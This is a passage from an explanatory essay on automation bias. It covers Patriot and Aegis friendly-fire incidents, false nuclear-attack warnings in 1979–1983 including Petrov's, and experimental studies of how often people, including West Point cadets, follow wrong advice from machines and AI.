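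About 100 miles to the south, a Patriot system had also misidentified the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. That crew was further from danger. According to Riggs, its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the pilot lived. The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from the war, since crews rarely have time to request permission when a ballistic missile is approaching. Fortunately, the Iraqis fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot was defending.

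### Crews trained to trust the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the US Defense Secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and none did any damage. According to the Army, the first was heading for a base with 4,000 soldiers. Anyone who criticises the crews for firing quickly has to take this record into account.

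The board traced the friendly-fire incidents to several weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF had worked very badly, as it often had in exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems also shared far less information than commanders assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's software, displays and procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted more operator control and better links between systems. Better links would have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, but the crews who shot at White were already linked, and the mistake spread through those links.

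Coyle asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, given that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. The crews believed they were firing at missiles, so an order not to fire at aircraft would not have stopped them.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable. He worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation" and asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. Hawley's team counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

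Hawley's explanation begins with "undisciplined automation", automating tasks without enough thought for the effect on the people who remain. Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. They gave little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them or how to train for them. One such task was catching the computer's errors. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, and the Army assumed, without ever testing it, that operators would make up for this.

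The Army also did not properly warn the operators. Its air-defence branch taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of drills, and inexperienced soldiers often held the key posts. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon to give to crews with so little training. Vane described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator with little practice at questioning the computer is unlikely to question it during that minute. Hawley therefore concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic.

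Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about most of this in a 1992 paper, to no effect. His explanation is a reconstruction, so it cannot prove that a better crew would have spared the Tornado. The best support for it comes from the crews who did not fire. Riggs reports that on the day after White's death, fifteen ballistic missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had shot him down. The battery had lost contact with its command post and had permission to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. They were apparently right, since friendly aircraft seem to have caused the alarms. The software was the same, but after one bad experience the crew had gone from accepting its alarms to rejecting them. If one of the fifteen missiles had been real, the decision not to fire could have led to the deaths of a great many soldiers.

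There were warnings before the war. A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks, but nobody told the units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines. In Kuwait, Riggs watched an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into a command post shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

Even a system that almost never made a mistake could have produced Patriot's fratricide rate of 18 per cent, because friendly flights far outnumbered missile engagements. The Defense Science Board compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engagement.

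Treat each sortie as one track, and assume that Patriot recognises 99 per cent of missiles. It then gives 9 × 0.99 = 8.91 correct alarms on average. If it mislabels one friendly track in 10,000 as a missile, it also gives 4.1 false alarms, and the share of all alarms that are false is

4.1 / (4.1 + 8.91) ≈ 0.32.

| Friendly tracks mislabelled (illustrative) | False alarms | Share of all alarms that are false |
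|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |

These error rates are illustrative, not measurements of Patriot. At the middle rate, the software correctly identifies 99.99 per cent of friendly aircraft, yet about a third of its alarms are false. If the error rate is 1 in 1,000, about four in five alarms are false. The actual rate was two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000.

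Counting one track per sortie is a simplification, because many aircraft never came near a Patriot and others passed several. About 60 batteries were in the field, and the board thought there could have been millions of occasions on which a Patriot might observe a friendly aircraft. If so, two shootdowns would be an error rate of no more than about two in a million, which would be very hard to improve with better software alone.

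The same software's alarms would be much more trustworthy in a war with more enemy missiles relative to friendly aircraft. If an enemy fired 200 missiles while 500 friendly aircraft were flying, and the software mistook 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft for missiles, it would raise 198 correct alarms and, on average, half a false one. Crews who had learned to fire immediately were prepared for that kind of war, but in Iraq friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles, so an alarm was worth checking whenever there was time.

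### The Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for a group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement, had been attacking ships in the Red Sea for more than a year. Like the Vincennes, the Gettysburg carried Aegis. According to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, the ship was the first cruiser of its class to go through a deep modernisation, which included its air-defence equipment.

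On the night of 21 December the Truman's aircraft attacked targets in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles earlier than the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg expected. A few hours later, as F/A-18s were returning to land, the Gettysburg fired at two of them within about a minute. The two airmen in the first jet ejected before the missile struck, and rescuers picked them up. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The crew had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

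The Navy published a heavily redacted version of its investigation a year later. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the findings in detail. The ship's IFF and Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had both been failing on and off. Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce radar coverage until shortly before they fired. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was also faulty.

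Meanwhile, the watch changed in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights. The new team did not know about the IFF malfunction, according to The Washington Times (2025). They also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. When the F/A-18s appeared on their screens as "unknown", the team mistook them for cruise missiles.

Because the crew did not know that IFF was broken, they could mistake the lack of a reply for evidence of a missile. Suppose, for illustration, that a working system gets a reply from 99 in 100 friendly aircraft and never from a missile. A missile is then a hundred times as likely as a friendly jet to give no reply. If the system is broken and gets no replies, both are equally likely to give none, and the crew can learn nothing from the lack of one. In *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025), Hope Hodge Seck reports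 that investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. This was automation bias, but the equipment had stayed silent, so there was no wrong recommendation for anyone to question.

The cruiser's crew also knew too little about their own side's plans. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. The Gettysburg's crew took no part in planning the strike, and several people on watch did not understand when or how the aircraft would return. When commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, the captain was surprised enough to call superiors.

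Around the time of the shots, someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". The officer in charge of the battle watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had finished their flights well before then, so only an almost immediate order could have made a difference.

The investigators mostly blamed the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the information available on the ship. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists only human causes: too little joint training, too little cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning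 that people on the cruiser did not speak up firmly enough. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failure contributed.

That is hard to believe, because the same article lists the IFF and radar malfunctions, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. One officer told reporters that the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers. The faults took away the quickest way to find out that the jets were friendly, though they did not force anyone to fire.

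### What had changed since 2003?

The 2024 Gettysburg case had much in common with the 2003 Patriot cases. In both years, identification friend or foe (IFF) was unreliable, and some people knew this, but nobody had fixed it. The people who most needed to know about the fault, the battery crews in Kuwait in 2003 and the new watch in 2024, were unaware of it. Crews were expecting missiles, and they had too little information about friendly movements to recognise the aircraft they saw as their own side's returning home.

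The wrong identification came from a different source in each case. Patriot displayed a missile symbol and the operators accepted it. According to the published findings, the Gettysburg's screens showed "unknown" and people concluded that the contacts were missiles, which is closer to what happened on the Vincennes. Patriot's automatic mode may explain how White died, but the Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet after its captain decided to fire.

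The Gettysburg's crew also had more reason to expect an attack. The Houthis had already tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times and had fired on the group that same night, so an unknown contact was much more likely to be a real missile than one over Iraq in 2003. But the cruiser had far more information than the isolated crew that shot down the Tornado. Unlike the 2003 cases, this one also involved a watch change and a finding against a commander. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted some of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group from poor equipment and lack of practice, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to ask more questions.

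## What stopped false computer warnings of nuclear attack?

Several times during the Cold War, computers showed officers watching for nuclear attack missiles that did not exist. In the American cases, officers caught the error by comparing the display with the satellites and radars that were supposed to be feeding it. In the best-known Soviet case, one officer had to rely mostly on his own judgement. Officers in this job dealt with ambiguous readings every day, and they usually had a little longer to find an error than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, which had about a minute.

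### From launch to decision

In the American system, satellites detected the heat of a rocket's exhaust shortly after launch, and ground radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), called this double detection a fundamental feature of the design, because each kind of sensor could check the other.

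All the sensors sent their data to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the national command centre in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland. These three also received some data directly from the satellites and from the radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles, so their officers could compare NORAD's results with the sensor data.

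When a reading looked suspicious, duty officers at the four posts discussed it by telephone in a "missile display conference". If a threat seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president.

In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. The total over the eighteen months was 3,850, or about seven a day. Only four threat assessment conferences took place in the same period, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

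Two of those four concerned real objects. In October 1979 a radar on the west coast mistook an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit for a missile from a submarine. William Odom, a military aide at the White House who was on the call, wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the radar reported "with high confidence" that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules called for a conference that included the Defense Secretary, and the duty officers considered holding one. In March 1980 Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise, and the projected landing area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) records that the conference ended after five minutes, when the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

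So many readings were harmless that duty officers had good reason to expect a false alarm at the start of each call. That made them less likely to overreact, but it could also have made them slow to believe a real attack. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained that he was disturbed by a "complacency" about false alerts.

False alarms were dangerous partly because of *launch on warning*, which means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before the first enemy warhead arrives. The purpose is to use the missiles before the enemy can destroy them in their silos, but unlike bombers, they can't be called back once launched. An intercontinental missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning. A 1975 estimate quoted by the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, was that American missiles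 would need about seven minutes after the president's decision to reach high altitude. That left roughly 18 to 23 minutes to assess the warning, reach the president, decide and send the order. An attack from submarines near the coast could leave far less time.

Harold Brown, President Carter's Defense Secretary, thought the option to launch on warning would deter the Soviet Union from attacking American missile silos. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, said that launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. In the autumn of 1979, Odom argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos anyway. The Carter administration kept the option in its war plan. The Reagan administration later said that it would not rely irrevocably on launching on warning, but wanted Soviet planners to stay uncertain about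 it.

### The exercise data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. The data came from a simulated attack used to test NORAD's computers and had somehow reached the live warning display. Because the simulation imitated the kind of attack the staff had trained for, they could not immediately tell from the display that the warning was false.

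Sensor data showed that the warning was false. According to Brown's secret explanation to Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's screen. A threat assessment conference concluded that the warning was false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes until NORAD judged that no attack was under way, perhaps because it counts to a later step.

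By then at least ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the president. What happened to the nuclear forces is less clear. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that crews in the underground missile launch centres received a preliminary warning, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes them strapping themselves into their chairs. Kimball (2019), an arms-control advocate, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. He had a department to defend, but he was writing privately to a president who could have checked. His account is compatible with a preliminary warning to the missile crews but not with a full alert.

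NORAD's investigators could not reproduce the failure in four months of tests, and their commander, Hartinger (1980), left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The Air Force then spent $16 million on a separate test centre so that nobody would need to test software on the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

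The alarm also frightened the Soviet leadership. In a message included in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own, which could set off a chain reaction. A Pentagon official would say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

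Timing also helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that tension between the two countries was low that day, so officers were sceptical from the start. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who has studied these accidents, argues that the officers might have reacted more strongly in a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment. During a missile test, the satellites would have shown real launches, and the check that worked in 1979 would have been much harder to interpret.

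### The changing numbers of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in a communications computer apparently began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they showed no missiles, and nobody at NORAD could see what the other posts were seeing.

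On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the reserve centre's showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody raised an alert. Six days later the fault came back and lasted longer. The times below come from *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), in which Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, pieces them together from declassified records.

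| Washington time, 3 June | False display | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | SAC apparently telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing |
| 2:27 | | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 to 2:29 | SAC's display cleared | NORAD reported all clear; crews shut down engines but stayed aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 ICBMs | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
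| 2:39 to 2:40 | Pentagon: 220 ICBMs, all of which had already landed | Pentagon called a display conference; NORAD judged the data false |
| 2:49 | | Pentagon called a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally stated that there was no attack |
| 2:57 to 2:58 | | The conference and then SAC's alert ended |

In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that officers recognised the error within two or three minutes. Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that the officers recognised it because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

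Yet the incident took 32 minutes to end, slightly longer than an ICBM takes to arrive. Hart and Goldwater say the threat assessment conference was meant to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous, and the timetable supports him. NORAD had called the data false nine minutes before that conference, and moving to the higher conference led Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post. Podvig blames procedures that assumed a Soviet attack might come at any minute. The officers' checklists did not include a step for questioning the display, and the officers did not feel free to add one.

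After 3 June NORAD added software to catch the error and ran its computers in the same arrangement as before to see if the fault would return. The fault returned on 6 June, and the new software missed it. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed 6 missiles and the reserve centre's showed 2,020. After three and a half minutes NORAD formally said there was no attack, again because the sensors had detected nothing. SAC had already sent its crews to their aircraft, and it kept them on alert until 17 minutes after the first false display. GAO seems to be mistaken in listing this as another threat assessment conference, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written the same day, says that the alarm stayed below that level.

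Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war. They thought it was prudent to start the bombers' engines, since the crews would have had only minutes to escape a real attack and senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before any bomber left on a nuclear mission. Brown defended starting the engines in the same way, but in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), he told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that his confidence in the computers had fallen further. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

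These judgements can be reconciled. People's actions stopped several steps short of a launch, and no one had to overrule a computer to prevent one. But twice in four days, SAC sent crews to their aircraft in response to a display that no sensor data supported, because its duty officer had orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack.

By one account, the alarm came much closer to reaching the president. Robert Gates, who worked at the White House and later ran the CIA, says in his memoir that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Odom called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates attributes the false alarm to exercise tapes, so the National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls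 to November 1979, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980.

June seems more likely. That alarm happened at about three in the morning in Washington, Odom listened to the conference, and the false displays of 200 submarine missiles and 2,020 ICBMs add up to 2,220. Gates heard the story second-hand from Brzezinski and could easily have mixed up two alarms. But if the calls took place that night, Brzezinski was preparing for nuclear war when the duty officers already believed the data were false.

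NORAD removed the missile count from its routine message and added a display showing what it was sending to the other command posts. SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data under most conditions before alerting the bombers. The diagnosis of a faulty chip may have been incomplete. Engineers could not make the suspect chip fail again, and Podvig notes that stray 2s in the count don't explain displays of 6 or 9,000 missiles. GAO found that false warnings had still not stopped by 1985.

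Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the officers could have recognised a real attack if false data had come first. The question was reasonable, but training officers for that situation is difficult, because those who have learned that an enemy might send false data before attacking will find it harder to dismiss a display full of nonsense.

### Petrov and the five launches

Soviet radars could give leaders at most about 15 minutes' warning. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), the Soviet Union built a satellite system called Oko ("eye") to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes, and put it into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Nine satellites monitored the American missile fields in turn. Their sensors pointed across the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and sunlight reflected from the ground would not interfere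 with detection.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the bunker near Moscow that checked Oko's warnings. A siren sounded and a large red screen showed the word "launch". The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A minute later it reported a second launch, then three more, and the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

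Forden and colleagues think the satellite had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. That night the satellite on watch, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line. High clouds over the base could have reflected far more light into the sensor than its designers had allowed for. As different clouds caught the sun, the computer would have registered further launches. This explanation is a reconstruction from the geometry, but it fits what the Soviet Union apparently did the next year, when it began keeping another satellite over the Atlantic to view the missile fields from a second angle.

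The high reliability rating was therefore of little use. The computer detected a bright light that looked like a missile's exhaust, but its program did not account for clouds that could look the same.

Petrov told David Hoffman of The Washington Post that he and his staff were in shock for 15 seconds. Less than five minutes after the alarm began, he decided it was false, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which quotes the interview. He then told his superiors. He reasoned mainly that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew the system had flaws, since his regular job was to improve its software, and he described a "funny feeling in my gut".

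Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) reports that ground radars showed nothing. At first this gave Petrov little evidence, because missiles from Montana would have been below the radars' horizon for about the first 15 minutes. He could not be sure the alarm was false until the missiles should have landed, which was about 23 minutes after his decision, according to a news report kept by the National Security Archive.

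His reasoning was good but not foolproof, because a country might fire a few missiles first to destroy its enemy's leaders or blind its radars. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a single rocket off Norway, carrying instruments to study the northern lights. It looked like an American submarine missile, and its path would have suited an attempt to blind the radars with a nuclear explosion. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. This time the satellites probably reassured Russian leaders by showing no launches from the American missile fields. The leaders still followed the rocket for roughly ten minutes before ending the alert, Forden and colleagues write.

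### Did Petrov prevent a war?

Many accounts say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, or may have. The BBC calls a Soviet retaliatory strike "almost certain" if he had reported an attack. Tensions were already high in the autumn of 1983. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and Soviet intelligence was using a computer model of the balance of power to look for signs that an American attack was becoming more likely. Petrov believed that if he had made a mistake, nobody above him could have corrected it.

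The chain of command suggests that retaliation did not depend on Petrov alone. Oko had already sent its alert to the General Staff automatically, so he could neither start a retaliation nor keep the warning from his superiors. At least three higher command centres would have assessed the warning, and the radars would have had time to contradict the satellites before any warheads arrived. According to Russian experts cited by Forden and colleagues, Soviet and later Russian doctrine required a massive attack before a launch, and five missiles would hardly have counted as one.

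Soviet plans in 1983 are harder to establish. One view is that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching, and that a satellite alarm could at most have led them to ready their forces to retaliate. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who became a leading critic of launch on warning, argued that as Soviet warning systems improved, the Soviet Union came to depend on launching before the warheads arrived. The documents that could settle this are not public. Even on Blair's view, it would have been strange to launch because of an alarm from a satellite system less than a year old while the radars showed nothing.

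So Petrov was probably not the only person who could have kept a reflection from leading to nuclear war. His report still mattered, because without it the General Staff would have had only a computer warning, at the highest level of confidence, that American missiles were on the way. If he had confirmed the launches, his superiors might have treated his opinion as a second piece of evidence, although it would have rested entirely on the same satellite.

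## How often do people follow wrong advice from a machine?

In published experiments, people followed a machine's wrong advice from about 4 per cent of the time to almost every time. The researchers set different tasks and counted different things, so the extremes are less far apart than they look. Experiments can also show how people would have done on the same problem without the machine, which accident investigators can seldom establish.

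### Accurate gauges and a fallible prompt

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment that later researchers often start from. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on a map or when a gauge went into the red. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this half that the aid could be wrong, and told everyone that the gauges were always right.

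*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the detailed results. Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, gave no prompt for six and gave a wrong instruction for six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt, or 41 per cent. Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 per cent. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 per cent, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

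Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid's correct prompts gained them about eleven correct responses, and its failures lost them about six. The aid would do more harm than good if an error it caused were more than about twice as harmful as an ordinary missed reading. That comparison is difficult in air defence, because missing a real attack can be as deadly as firing on an airliner.

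The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They guessed that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, but its prompts and its instructions were each right 94 per cent of the time. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds. In a second experiment, 144 students followed 54 per cent of the wrong instructions, and having a partner to help watch the screen made no difference.

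Pilots made the same kind of mistake as students playing an unfamiliar game, who may care little about the result. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire, but almost all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

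### Redirecting missiles and supervising drones

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether people follow wrong advice in a military task. The US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight, and expected to launch as many as 128 in one strike. Sixty-four students trained for about an hour and a half, then used a printed table to choose which missile to send against a newly discovered target. In one of their two trials, the table also ranked the suitable missiles. Half of the students received a piece of intelligence that the ranking algorithm could not take into account and that made its first choice wrong.

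The ranking made people faster. It had no significant effect on accuracy overall, but students gave more wrong answers when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 40). This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it seems, because the students with the wrong ranking also had an extra fact to consider, which may have made their problem harder.

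Comparing wrong advice with no advice is more informative. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) with pilots dealing with ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots given accurate advice handled the icing better than those given none, and pilots given wrong advice handled it worse than those given none.

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied people under heavier pressure. Twelve participants, recruited for their military, flying or drone experience, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Text messages occasionally cancelled a target. In total, the participants destroyed seven cancelled targets when they were busy and one when they were not. There were nominally three cancellations in each busy session and two in each quiet one, so the error rates were roughly 19 and 4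 per cent.

It is less clear that automation caused the mistakes. In the most automated version, the computer fired unless the operator vetoed the shot, and Cummings and Mitchell attribute this group's mistakes to automation bias. But the other three groups fired by hand, and among them the group with the least help, a plain table of times, also destroyed more cancelled targets than the two with a graphical timeline. With three people in each group, none of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment is better evidence that overloaded people miss cancellations, whether or not a machine fires for them.

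### Is a little knowledge worse than none?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to look.

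After each person gave a first answer, an adviser usually gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change the answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, their chance of switching depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for people with the most. In the raw data, switching peaked near the average index score, which was only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

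Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who know nothing about AI may be wary of it, while those who have used a few applications have seen what it can do but may not yet have learned where it fails.

The curve is weaker evidence for this than the size of the sample suggests. It includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures all reliance on advice, only some of which was over-reliance. The average person got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and so had good reason to take advice from almost any source. The top of the curve also rests on very few people, since only 25 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

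A less prominent result fits the theory better. Among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose with AI background, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. Those with more background seem to have been better at recognising when to follow the advice.

People also defer to human advisers. When the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, people switched their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst. They favoured the AI only when the adviser was described as still in testing. Some of what looks like automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice.

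### The West Point cadets

The earlier survey tested members of the general public, who do not identify aircraft as part of their job. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to future officers at the United States Military Academy at West Point. Of the 529 cadets invited in May 2025, 236 completed it for a very small amount of course credit. The researchers compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

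The main comparison covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Trials analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Followed wrong advice, estimate for trials with wrong advice only | 18.2% | 8.3% |

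The two sets of figures for following wrong advice differ because one is a share of all trials and the other is a share of only those in which the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong in about half of the 1,592 civilian trials and 516 cadet trials. Dividing the same 143 and 20 errors by half as many trials gives about 18 and 8 per cent, close to the estimates in the last row. Those estimates come from a regression on 870 trials with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals are 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets.

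Even the higher figures understate how often people abandoned a correct answer, because they include trials in which someone misidentified the aircraft at first and then received wrong advice that matched their answer. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, cadets gave up a correct answer in about 10 per cent of the trials in which the AI's advice contradicted it, and civilians in about 35 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because the practice rounds had no time limit and hid nothing.

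The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues concluded that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. They describe the trials as ones in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the analysis has 516 trials, which is too many for that. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, one would expect only about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, including advice that agreed with the person's first answer.

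The "rejections" apparently include people who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. About 258 of the cadets' trials would have had correct advice. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of these, and most of the 229 "rejections" were cases of agreement. The near-identical rates of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent are therefore weak evidence of whether cadets are more or less averse to algorithms than civilians. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

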